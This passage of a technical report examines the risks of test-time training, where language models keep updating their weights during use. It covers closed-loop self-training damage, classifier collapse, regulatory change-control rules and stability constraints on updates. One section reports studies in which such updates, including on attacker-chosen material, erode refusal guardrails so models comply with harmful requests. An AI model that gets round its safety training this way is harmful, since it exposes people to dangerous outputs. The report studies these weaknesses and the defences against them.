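The outer loop can lower this quantity by finding starting weights W₀ that predict the second chunk better before any update, or by finding starting weights at which the two gradients agree more. Lowering it on average over many texts favors weights for which learning from one chunk tends to help with the next. Sun and colleagues' classifier depends on such agreement already existing, whereas TTT-E2E trains for it.

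The case for trusting untested updates in a model like TTT-E2E then runs as follows:

1. In training, the outer loop runs the same updates that the model will make in use.
2. It measures the loss on text that the updates have not yet used.
3. It covers so many texts that a low average loss is unlikely to be luck.
4. The text that the model handles in use resembles the training text.
5. The updates will therefore keep the average loss low in use.

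The second premise holds exactly for TTT-E2E, which predicts every token before training on it. The third is well supported, because Tandon and colleagues measured the results on books they kept out of training.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion applies only to the average. Suppose an update rule lowers the loss by 0.02 nats on 99 texts and raises it by 0.5 on one. The average still falls by about 0.015, so the rule looks like an improvement. A gate with suitable data could reject the harmful updates on the hundredth text, but the outer loop cannot, because it has already finished by then.

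TTT-E2E produces some of the evidence that a gate would need. Its loss on each new chunk shows how well the latest weights predict text they haven't trained on. But it doesn't run the previous weights on the same chunk, so if the loss goes up, the last update may have done harm, or the book may have reached a harder passage.

The first and fourth premises weaken when the model runs for longer than it did in training. Tandon and colleagues trained one model on texts of 8,000 tokens and then fine-tuned five versions of it, one for each length up to 128,000. In their main results, they tested each version at its own length. The model updated about once every 1,000 tokens, so the longest training runs contained about 128 updates, and the outer loop never measured the effect of more. Even within these lengths, fine-tuning became unstable beyond 32,000 tokens for the models with 125 and 350 million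 parameters, and the 760-million-parameter model needed larger training batches at the longest lengths. Running a model differently from how it was trained can do harm in short runs too. Extra inner steps, for example, worsened the predictions of Liu and colleagues' models.

New kinds of input weaken the fourth premise further. Tandon and colleagues trained their models on web text and then on books. In the first stage, they dropped every document shorter than 8,000 tokens to avoid resetting the fast weights between documents packed into the same training sequence. The outer loop therefore had little chance to prepare the model for a session that jumps between short, unrelated documents. VentureBeat presents TTT-E2E as a way for business software to process long documents, support tickets and logs. A stream of tickets is more like such a session than like a book.

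The training data also seems to affect the method's advantage. Tandon and colleagues report that TTT-E2E's results worsened slightly relative to full attention as training continued on an older web dataset, but not on two newer ones. They call this observation anecdotal.

The first premise is false when the model trains on its own output. In the outer loop, the text is fixed before the updates begin. An update that makes the model slightly more repetitive raises the loss a little on the next chunk, but training on that chunk's ordinary wording can correct the mistake. In a closed loop, the updated model writes the next chunk, which may be more repetitive too, and then trains on it. The outer loop can't penalize this feedback because no update during training changes the text that follows. Luo and colleagues found that serious damage from such feedback appears only in runs much longer than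 the one Tandon and colleagues tried.

Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model could train on its own filtered or rephrased version of what it has just read, which might keep misleading material out of the fast weights. They leave this for future work. An outer loop that included the rephrasing could at least measure whether the method helps on average.

### Is a changing model any harder to test?

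Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on benchmarks and hostile inputs to look for failures. If the weights are frozen, users receive the same model that passed these tests, but with test-time training they receive the starting weights and a procedure for changing them.

Yu Sun, who led the TTT-E2E project, argues that this is less of a change than it sounds. "You should think of the model as an RNN with a huge hidden state," he told VentureBeat. An RNN is a recurrent neural network, and its hidden state is the numbers it carries from one step to the next. Sun says that a company comfortable deploying ordinary transformers or RNNs should find test-time training about as stable.

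The comparison is mathematically sound. Both systems have the form

new state = F(old state, input)

output = G(old state, input)

In an RNN, the state is a list of activations, and in TTT-E2E it includes the fast weights. The update rule F and the output rule G stay fixed in both. Given the same starting state, inputs in the same order and the same random choices, either system produces the same output every time. A chatbot with frozen weights also answers differently after different conversations, because its internal cache of the conversation is a kind of state. Changing weights therefore don't make TTT-E2E a new kind of system, and a developer can test it in the same basic way as the others, by running it on many sequences and checking the outputs.

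The reply is less convincing about how much testing is enough, and one reason is the size of the hidden state. In the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model, that state contains 88 million numbers, compared with 18 million in a version that updates smaller networks in every layer. A larger state lets the model retain more from a document, but it also means earlier input can affect the model's behavior in more ways.

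The raw count is a poor measure of this danger, however. In a model of this size, with 24 layers and the usual vector length of 1,536, an ordinary attention cache stores about 74,000 numbers per token as keys and values. The 88 million fast weights are therefore as many numbers as the cache stores for about 1,200 tokens, far fewer than the 8,000 tokens in the model's own attention window.

The more important difference between cached entries and fast weights is how they affect later processing. Each cached entry comes from a particular position in the text, affects later tokens only as far as attention selects it, and disappears once it leaves the window. A fast-weight matrix combines the effects of everything the model has read, and any change to it alters how the model processes every later token. An engineer can delete a suspect sentence from the prompt and rerun the model, but removing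 that sentence's effect from the fast weights requires returning to an earlier state and repeating all the later updates.

A separate objection concerns how long the fast weights last. If they return to their starting values after every document, the developer only needs to test runs as long as a document. But Sun told VentureBeat that test-time training will eventually allow a compressed memory of billions of tokens. At TTT-E2E's current rate, 1 billion tokens would mean about 1 million updates, compared with 128 in the longest training run. Behavior after 128 updates may not predict behavior after a million, whether the state consists of weights or activations.

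The last objection is that each user's history produces a different model. Gabe Goodhart, IBM's chief architect of AI open innovation, raised it in an IBM interview about Nested Learning, a related Google method. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," he said of models with static weights. A continually learning model could behave differently for different users, which he said raises security and consistency problems. Prompts and stored notes already create some of these differences, but people can read a prompt or a note much more easily than a change to millions of weights.

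Even the order of the inputs can matter. If the delta-rule memory stores its two pairs in the opposite order, it becomes

W = [1 0; 2 0.8]

This memory returns the correct (1, 2) for the first key, but for the second it returns (0.6, 1.84) instead of (0, 1). Ten documents can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, and each order can leave the memory in a different state.

A developer can test only a sample of these histories. If 1 percent of sessions end badly, 300 randomly chosen test sessions would all look fine about 5 percent of the time. After a clean result on 300 sessions, there could still be 10,000 bad ones in every million. The calculation also assumes that the test sessions resemble the ones users will have, the same assumption that weakened the case for the outer loop. Frozen models face this problem too, but fewer past inputs can affect each answer.

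Sun is right that the problem is one of degree, but his claim that stability is comparable still needs evidence from runs as long and varied as the ones he expects. VentureBeat's article contains none. A release test can support a claim such as "this model stays reliable on single documents of up to 128,000 tokens", but it provides much weaker evidence about a model that learns from one user for a year.

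### How regulators approve changes in advance

Some regulators oversee products that change after approval. One option is to approve a planned range of changes at the start, so the developer doesn't need permission for each one. The test then applies to the plan as well as to the original product.

The EU AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the same organization keeps using the system (European Commission, *Article 43*).

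The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they enter the market. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the reasoning behind the provision, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes. If the intended purpose changes, the product becomes a new system and needs its own assessment.

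It isn't obvious what this exception requires for test-time training. The provider can describe the update rule exactly but can't list the weights it will produce for each user. The exception also refers to changes in performance, so describing the rule is probably not enough. The provider might instead commit to a range, such as accuracy above 90 percent on a reference test. Supporting that commitment would require evidence about many possible histories, and checking it after release would require repeated tests.

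If Sun is right that the fast weights are only a form of memory, a provider could argue that the system doesn't "continue to learn" in the Act's sense. That argument seems strongest for a classifier that resets after every picture, since it always returns to the state that the assessment covered. It is weaker for a model that carries its updates from one user or month to the next.

Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also put suitable measures in place against any such feedback loops. A model training on its own biased text closely fits this description. The provision doesn't require a test before each update, so a developer could try to satisfy it by other means, such as excluding generated text from training.

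The rules may be harder to apply to medical devices, which must also meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* that it is unclear how the two sets of assessment rules apply to devices that keep learning. The main question is whether a device's changes to itself can trigger a new assessment.

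The EU has also postponed these obligations. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Providers therefore have seen little so far of how authorities will interpret the exception for learning systems.

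The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described there without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

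The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing section includes performance criteria that each modification has to meet. The FDA can therefore approve a range of changes in advance and still require a test for each one. This suits a manufacturer that retrains a model a few times a year. A device that took a gradient step for every patient would have to run that test automatically, with suitable data available each time.

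## What happens when untested updates accumulate?

A release test covers a limited number of updates, and several groups have measured what happens when a model keeps updating for much longer. The oldest results come from image classifiers. Researchers first tested Tent and its successors on one kind of image damage at a time and reset the model before each. But a camera in use might be exposed to fog, then rain, then dust on the lens, and the model would keep its updates throughout.

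### Classifiers that adapt for too long

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this situation. Each stream contains 7.5 million pictures, and one kind of damage fades out as another fades in. A model that updates after every 64 pictures makes about 117,000 updates per stream. The difficulty stays constant within a stream, so a lasting fall in accuracy comes from the model rather than from harder pictures. Press and colleagues call a model "collapsed" once it is less accurate than the same model without any updates.

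The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on streams of three difficulty levels.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed normalization statistics, no gradient steps | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Recomputing the normalization statistics alone helped at every level, but with Tent's gradient steps added, accuracy on the easy streams fell from 42.6 to 3.9 percent. The same kind of step had improved accuracy in Tent's original experiments, so it can help over a short run and still ruin the model over a long one.

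Shorter tests can miss the problem completely. ETA, which is EATA without the penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values, showed no sign of it on an older benchmark with a tenth as many images. It scored 43.8 percent there, compared with 18.0 percent for the unadapted model.

RDumb uses ETA's updates but returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. This crude method beat all the others in the table. It loses little at each reset because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 steps. EATA was the only earlier gradient-based method that stayed above the unadapted model at all three levels, but it collapsed when Press and colleagues switched to a vision transformer, scoring 38.5 percent on the medium streams compared with 42.0 for the unadapted transformer.

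When a model collapses, it gives nearly every picture the same few labels. This can make its predictions very confident, and each update on those labels makes them more likely. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tracked how often ETA predicted ten particular classes during a hard stream. ETA's predictions were varied at first, then narrowed abruptly until it no longer predicted any of the ten.

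### Have newer methods fixed this?

The 2023 results are old, and many newer methods include some protection against collapse. Lim and colleagues ran ten methods from 2022 to 2025 in a single codebase. Six did worse than the unadapted model on the hard streams, and four did worse on the easy ones. The hard streams are extreme, since the unadapted model gets only about 1 percent of the pictures right and almost every label a method learns from is wrong. But some methods also collapsed on the easy streams, where the unadapted model is right about a third of the time.

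A method that improves accuracy on easy streams can reduce it on hard ones. In Lim and colleagues' comparison using a vision transformer, a 2025 method called REM had the highest accuracy on the easy streams, at 66.2 percent against 54.9 for the unadapted model. On the hard streams it averaged 11.0 percent against the unadapted model's 14.8, with large differences between runs.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same long-run decline on images that differ from the training data in ways other than artificial damage. It also reports the decline in newer methods that get their labels from a slowly changing average of the model, even though the averaging should in theory prevent it.

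It is less clear whether periodic resets still beat the best alternatives. ROID, a 2024 method that keeps blending the original weights back into the model, never collapsed in Lim and colleagues' main comparison. Adding resets raised ROID's accuracy from 14.3 to 25.7 percent in their test with a vision transformer on the hard streams. But *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that every reset-based method did worse than ROID alone with the same architecture and difficulty level. ROID's accuracy varied widely between runs in Lim and colleagues' experiment, which may explain part of the conflict. A reset also helps less if the original model classifies the pictures poorly.

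Accumulated updates do not always do harm. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four severe kinds of damage 20 times, and ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6 percent in the first round to 35.8 percent in the last. When they instead repeated four visual styles, using a dataset with only 109 classes, accuracy fell from 41.2 to 34.2 percent. ETA had no way to detect whether its accuracy was rising or falling in either case.

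### A model that writes its own training data

In a closed loop, each update changes the text that the model learns from next, whereas an image classifier's updates can't change the next picture. Luo and colleagues studied such loops in an October 2026 preprint, mainly with TTT-E2E models.

Each stream was 128K tokens long (K = 1,024). It began with 8K tokens from a book. The model then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens and computed one gradient step on each. In one version of the run, the model kept every update, while in the control it discarded the updates from generated text but still had that text in its attention window. In both versions, the model kept what it had learned from the book's opening.

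At 15 points in the stream, Luo and colleagues paused the model and measured its loss on human-written passages from later in the same book, which the model had not yet seen. They then restored the model's exact state, so the measurement couldn't affect the rest of the run. The added loss in the table is the rise in loss when the model kept its updates, minus the rise in the control.

| Model | Added loss, in nats |
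|---|---|
| TTT-E2E, 125 million parameters | 3.01 |
| TTT-E2E, 760 million parameters | 6.00 |
| TTT-E2E, 3 billion parameters | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning rate 0.0001 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.03 |

When the loss rises by 3.01 nats, the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls to about a twentieth of what it was. When the loss rises by 0.40 nats, the probability falls by about a third. In the 125-million-parameter control, the loss rose only from 3.35 to 3.38, while the version that kept its updates ended at 6.39.

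Qwen3-4B is an ordinary language model with no fast-weight layers. Luo and colleagues applied Adam, a standard training algorithm, to one matrix in each of its last four layers. The failure therefore doesn't depend on TTT-E2E's special training. The result at the lower learning rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a longer run might still show damage.

The damage takes time to appear. The two versions stayed close over the 8K generated tokens that Tandon and colleagues had tested, and diverged only after many more updates.

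We can't conclude from the table that larger models are safer. The 760-million-parameter model did worse than the smallest one. Luo and colleagues trained those two themselves but used the released 3-billion-parameter model, so it differed from them in training as well as size.

### A frozen writer removes the damage

To check whether generated text was simply bad training material, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write all the chunks while a separate copy learned from them. The learner still took a step on every chunk, but its updates could no longer affect what it read next.

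The added loss dropped to 0.05 nats for the 125-million-parameter model and 0.07 for the 760-million-parameter one, a reduction of more than 98 percent, even though the learner's weights moved farther from their starting values than in the closed loop. The serious harm came from having the updated model generate its next training text, since training on synthetic text did little harm by itself.

In a separate run on eight books, Luo and colleagues also measured how much of the late text consisted of repeated four-token sequences. It was 99 percent in the closed loop, 2 percent in the control and under 1 percent with the frozen writer.

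### Reading bad text and learning from it

By the end of a closed-loop run, the model has both changed weights and a context window full of repetitive text, and either could raise its loss. To separate the two effects, Luo and colleagues saved the degraded text from one run and gave it to a model that had adapted to different books. This model processed the text once without updates and once with them, starting from the same state each time.

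With the 125-million-parameter model, reading the recording raised the loss on human-written text by 1.61 nats above the control. Reading it and keeping the updates raised the loss by 3.87 nats, so the updates added another 2.27. Clearing the context would remove the bad text but not the loss added by the updates, which would remain in the weights.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, learning from the text raised the loss by 0.19 nats compared with only reading it. The loss rose on average for each of the six books that produced recordings and each of the six that the receiving models adapted to. This is the most direct evidence of harm at that size, since both passes used the same tokens.

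### What a single update does

Luo and colleagues ran their paired test, in which only one of two identical copies keeps an update, after three kinds of history. The table shows how keeping the update changed the 125-million-parameter model's loss.

| Earlier history | Loss on the chunk it learned from | Loss on the next human-written passage |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from generated text discarded | −0.137 | +0.005 |
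| Closed loop | −0.035 | +0.038 |
| Updates from a frozen writer's text | −0.145 | +0.002 |

In all three cases the update improved prediction of its source and slightly worsened prediction of new text. The harm was smallest in the case where the inner loss dropped most.

In the closed loop, one update raised the loss by 0.006 nats at the first generated chunk and by 0.113 at the ninety-seventh. If every update had raised the loss by as much as the first and the increases added up, 105 updates would have raised it by about 0.65 nats, far less than the 3.01 that Luo and colleagues measured. When the model had discarded its earlier updates or learned from a frozen writer, the increase from each new update didn't grow. Part of the danger is therefore that damaged models produce more damaging updates.

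How closely the gradients of the source text and the new passage agree helps explain which updates do harm. Luo and colleagues measured this agreement with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite. They then ranked 96 updates by cosine and by measured harm, and compared the two rankings.

| Model and earlier history | Correlation of cosine with harm | Correlation of predicted loss change with harm |
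|---|---|---|
| 125 million, closed loop | −0.50 | +0.70 |
| 125 million, updates discarded | −0.79 | +0.79 |
| 760 million, closed loop | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| 760 million, updates discarded | −0.73 | +0.75 |

The negative correlations mean that stronger conflict went with greater harm. The last column is a prediction, based on the new passage's gradient, of how much the proposed weight change will raise the loss on that passage. Both signals require a piece of human-written text.

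The closed loop also lowered the average cosine between the gradients of generated and human-written text, from near zero when the model had discarded its earlier updates to about −0.1. In the same damaged models, the gradients of two human-written passages had an average cosine of 0.48, presumably because almost any human writing would pull the weights back in a similar direction.

### Does the sampling method cause the loop?

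There is a theoretical reason to expect less damage than this. Suppose a model samples its next token x from its own probabilities p(x) and then takes a small step to make that token more likely. Averaged over all the tokens it might have drawn, the change is zero:

Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total has no gradient. On average, the model's own samples have nothing to teach it.

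However, language models often don't sample this way. In Luo and colleagues' main runs, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 95 percent of the probability. The excluded tokens never appeared in the generated text, so training on that text tended to make them even less likely.

When the researchers let the model sample from all its tokens, the added loss at the end of the stream fell from 3.01 to 1.45 nats, but it was rising faster there than under the usual method. Cutting off rare tokens makes the problem worse, but the problem also occurs without it. The zero average applies to tiny steps from a fixed context. In a real stream, the steps are larger and each one changes the text that follows, so chance movements don't necessarily cancel.

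### A few runs do most of the harm

The damage varies widely between runs. Luo and colleagues took eight-chunk passages from seven points in each of 24 generated streams and gave each passage to three receiving models, which made 504 comparisons. In each, they measured how much damage learning from the passage did beyond the effect of reading it.

Early in the streams, the average harm to a receiving model was 0.044 nats per passage and the median was 0.042, so a typical passage was about as harmful as the average. By the last point, the average had risen to 0.751 nats while the median had fallen to 0.006. Twelve of the 72 late comparisons showed harm above 0.5 nats, and all twelve came from the same four streams. Once a stream's passages had become that harmful, its later passages remained so.

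This pattern is easy to miss in testing. Someone who checked three of the 24 streams at random would have a 56 percent chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Late position and repetition are both signs of some risk, but most late passages were harmless, so neither is enough to tell which updates to avoid.

### Human-written text interrupts the loop

Most systems receive outside text, such as a user's reply or a new document, before they have written 100,000 tokens. To imitate this, Luo and colleagues replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with human-written ones and kept all the updates.

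| Human-written chunks | Longest run of generated chunks | Added loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 1.19 |
| 5, evenly spaced | 17 | 1.03 |
| 11, evenly spaced | 8 | 0.44 |
| 21, evenly spaced | 4 | 0.08 |
| 33, evenly spaced | 3 | 0.07 |
| 33, in bursts | 12 | 0.72 |

These runs used longer books than the main experiment, so their starting figure is 1.19 instead of 3.01. The 33 human-written chunks helped far less when they came in bursts than when they were evenly spaced. The longest stretch without outside text seems to matter more than the total amount of it.

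On this evidence, a model that exchanges short messages with a person is at much lower risk than one that writes alone for hours. The comparison is only suggestive, because the inserted chunks were long passages from books, while a user's messages may be a few words each.

### The same updates can help

Updating during use can still help. When the 125-million-parameter model processed eleven books without generating any text, keeping the updates lowered its loss by 0.034 nats compared with processing the same books without updates. The gain is small compared with the damage in the closed loop, but it must have come from the updates, because the text was identical in both cases.

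The contrast is clearest for Qwen3-4B. At the higher learning rate, it gained 0.168 nats from human-written text and lost 1.23 nats in the closed loop. At the lower rate, it still gained 0.139 nats from human-written text and had no measurable loss in the closed loop. The gain estimates come from only eight books, but they suggest that a lower learning rate can preserve much of the benefit over this distance.

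The study is a recent preprint, limited mainly by its scale and material. Its language-modeling experiments use models with at most 4 billion parameters and text almost entirely from books. The comparison across model sizes uses six books with five runs each. Loss on human-written text is also only one measure of quality.

Luo and colleagues ran two tests with agents that learned from their own actions and kept the updates from one task to the next. In WebShop, a simulated online store, keeping every update lowered the share of fully correct purchases from 16.0 to 10.5 percent, but raised the average score, which gives partial credit, from 0.33 to 0.44. Whether the updates helped therefore depends on whether partly correct purchases count.

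The other test used a model with 27 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. Without updates, the agent completed 87 percent of the 134 tasks in the second part of the test, which used unfamiliar settings. With every update kept, two of the three runs completed none of these tasks and the third completed 83 percent, so some runs again failed badly while another stayed close to normal. Two runs also completed nothing when the researchers multiplied each weight change by 16. Even the main experiment multiplied each change by 8, so it is weak evidence about ordinary step sizes.

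### Updates within a single agent task

*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied much shorter loops. Its agent also worked on ALFWorld, with up to 50 actions per task. After every five actions, the agent took two gradient steps on a low-rank adapter, which it reset at the end of each task. It could therefore make only about ten updates before each reset.

They compared three sources of training text: the agent's own reasoning and actions, the environment's latest response, and a summary of progress. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

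| Model | No updates | Own output | Environment | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 21.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7 | 53.1 | 51.0 | 52.1 |

Untested updates didn't cause a general collapse here. Most differences were small, and many could be due to chance. But the averages hide a problem in the failed tasks. An agent that gets stuck tries the same thing repeatedly, then trains on those attempts, which makes it more likely to try the same thing again. In failed tasks, the overlap between new and earlier training text rose early and stayed high. The agent's predictions also moved far from those of the original model.

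Wang and colleagues responded by giving repeated text less influence. If a token belongs to a three-token phrase that has appeared f times in earlier updates, its loss gets the weight

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

New phrases have a weight of 1, and a phrase that has already appeared three times has a weight of one quarter. With this change, called aTTT, Qwen3.5-9B completed 55.7 percent of tasks when learning from its own output, 5.0 points more than without updates. That is the largest gain among nine combinations of model and training text, so it probably slightly overstates the method's benefit. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, aTTT raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 57.8 to 62.7 percent.

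The weighting screens the training text but doesn't test whether an update helped. Wang and colleagues don't claim that repetition causes the failures, since a stuck agent would repeat itself anyway. When Luo and colleagues tried repetition weighting on their much longer book streams, 54 percent of the damage remained. The agents fared better, seemingly in large part because their tasks were short and ended with a reset.

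### Does safety training survive?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this behavior depends on the weights. A gradient step that lowers next-token loss on a document changes those weights but does nothing to preserve the refusal behavior. There is little evidence on how well it survives such updates.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested several open models on 50 harmful requests and counted a failure when at least one of ten answers complied. Without updates, the models failed on an average of 4 percent of the requests. When the models first trained on the text of the request alone, the average rose to 17 percent, although the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, barely changed. When an attacker could also choose the training material, the guardrails largely failed even in the large models.

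As a partial defense, Antonelli and colleagues propose that the provider keep a private set of harmful texts and flag any update that makes them much easier to predict. This check tests the update itself, though they expect attackers could learn to evade it.

The models in this experiment reset after every answer, so it measures the effect of a few steps, not of accumulation. It remains unclear whether a long series of ordinary, non-hostile documents would gradually weaken a model's refusals.

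Some harmful inputs may reach a model that keeps its updates. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined this for TTRL, which rewards the majority answer, by mixing harmful requests into a stream of math problems. Training strengthened the model's existing tendency, whether it had mostly refused such requests or mostly complied. The effect was larger for refusals, probably because they resemble one another and so form a clear majority. In both cases, the model also became worse at the math it was meant to learn.

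## Which design constraints keep the updates bounded and stable?

Few designers test individual updates, but nearly all restrict them by capping the size of each step, letting old updates fade, choosing which weights can change, or resetting the weights at intervals. Researchers say all of these make test-time training "stable", a word they use for three different aims.

The design constraints have three aims. The first is to keep repeated updates from pushing the weights beyond the range the computer can represent. The second is to preserve what the model learned before use and what it stored earlier in the session. The third is to keep the model's behavior from getting worse, which we can measure by its loss on independent data.

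A design can achieve one aim and fail another. For example, a memory that is erased after every token keeps its values small but retains no information from earlier tokens. An image classifier can also collapse, giving nearly every picture the same label, while all its weights look ordinary.

### How large can a write be?

We can calculate the largest safe step exactly for a matrix memory that uses the delta rule. Each write multiplies the error for its key k by 1 − η‖k‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖k‖ is the length of the key. Repeated writes to one key shrink its error only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η‖k‖² must be between 0 and 2. The table shows what happens with a key of length 1.

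| Learning rate η | Factor per write | Size of the error after ten writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 1/1,000 of the original |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | about 1/1,000 of the original |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | about 58 times the original |

At 1.5, each write overshoots the target but lands closer to it than before, whereas at 2.5 each write lands farther away. An error that started at 1 would, after 28 writes at 2.5, exceed 65,504, the largest number the common half-precision format can hold.

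Stability depends on the key's length as well as the learning rate. With η at 0.1, a key of length 4 is safe because η‖k‖² is 1.6, but a key of length 5 gives 2.5, which exceeds the limit. Key length varies from token to token, so a fixed learning rate can work for thousands of tokens and then fail on an unusually long key.

Designers avoid this by taking the key's length out of the calculation. Many versions of DeltaNet rescale every key to length 1. The Falcon layers of Zhang and colleagues instead divide the step by the key's squared length, a method that comes from signal processing. In its simplest form, the learning rate is

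η = β/(‖k‖² + ε), with β between 0 and 2

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The error factor is then close to 1 − β for a key of any length. Falcon also scales its keys, but to a typical size of 1 per coordinate, which Zhang and colleagues found more stable in low-precision arithmetic than a total length of 1. A key with 128 coordinates then has a squared length of about 128. Without the division, η would have to stay below about 0.016.

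Many layers compute the strength of each write from the current token and pass it through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The outer loop can then learn which tokens should get a strong write, and no token can produce a step beyond the limit. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) note in *Gated Delta Networks* that a range of 0 to 2 can also be useful. A strength close to 2 reverses the sign of what the memory holds for a key, which helps a layer track something that switches back and forth.

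Adjusting the strength of each write can also protect older content. *TTT3R* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) modifies a model that reconstructs a 3D scene from a stream of pictures. The original model had trained mostly on sequences of 64 frames and forgot earlier views on much longer ones. *TTT3R* sets the strength of each write by how well the new picture matches the memory, so a poor match changes the memory less. This needs no further training, and the paper reports a twofold improvement over the baselines in estimating the camera's position and direction.

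### A safe step can still build a large memory

Zhang and colleagues prove that a step within the limit lowers the inner loss on the current pair. They add that the step may not lower the total loss over all pairs or improve the whole model's predictions. In the earlier delta-rule example, for instance, storing a second pair perfectly damaged the first.

Even the numbers aren't safe. Suppose a text keeps alternating between two similar keys with opposite values:

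- the key (1, 0) with the value 1
- the key (0.96, 0.28) with the value −1

Both keys have length 1, and with η = 1 every write brings its own error to zero. But the only memory that fits both pairs is W = [1 −7], and repeated writes slowly move the memory towards it. After 50 rounds, the second entry is about −6.9, so a query of (0, 1) returns about −6.9, although no value in the text was larger than 1.

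To find a general bound, measure the size of the memory by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With keys of length 1 and η between 0 and 2, the part of the write that removes old content can't increase the norm. The part that adds the new value contributes at most η‖v‖. So

new norm ≤ old norm + η‖v‖

If η‖v‖ is 1, this bound allows a norm of 1,000 after 1,000 writes. Real memories usually grow more slowly because many writes overlap or cancel, but the inequality gives no fixed upper limit on the norm.

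### Forgetting as a limit on size

A ceiling appears if the layer multiplies the old memory by a number α below 1 before each write:

new norm ≤ α × old norm + η‖v‖

Starting from an empty memory, the bound after many writes is η‖v‖(1 + α + α² + …), which adds up to

η‖v‖/(1 − α)

With α = 0.95 and η‖v‖ = 1, the norm cannot exceed 20, because at that size decay subtracts 1 per step and the new write adds at most 1.

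The same α determines how quickly the memory decays. The table's values apply when later writes don't change the item and only decay weakens it.

| α | Largest possible norm | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.6% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

A decay that keeps the numbers small therefore erases a long document's opening, while one that preserves it provides hardly any bound.

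This conflict also arises outside matrix memories. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, studied recurrent forecasting models in which each step multiplies the difference between any two states by at most ρ, a fixed number below 1. An input j steps back can then have an influence of at most a constant times ρ to the power j − 1, even if the model is nonlinear. In some processes, the importance of past inputs falls more slowly, as a power of their age. Song proves that a model can forecast such a process with vanishing error only if ρ approaches 1, where the guarantee of stability ends. Moving ρ towards 1 doesn't by itself make the forecasts accurate.

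### Gated DeltaNet

Gated DeltaNet partly escapes this conflict by choosing a different decay for each token. Its update combines decay with the delta rule:

W ← αW(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The layer computes both α and η from the current token. The word "gated" refers to the multiplier α, not to testing an update and deciding whether to keep it.

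Yang and colleagues combined decay with the delta rule in Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2 has only decay, so it can't forget one item without weakening everything else equally. DeltaNet has only the delta rule, so it can correct one item at a time but can't quickly clear its memory when the text changes subject. In Gated DeltaNet, a decay factor α near 0 clears the memory, and an α near 1 leaves an ordinary delta-rule update.

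They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether each could find one detail in a text of 4,000 tokens.

| Layer | Decay | Delta rule | Passkey | Number | Random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | No | Yes | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba2 | Yes | No | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | Yes | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

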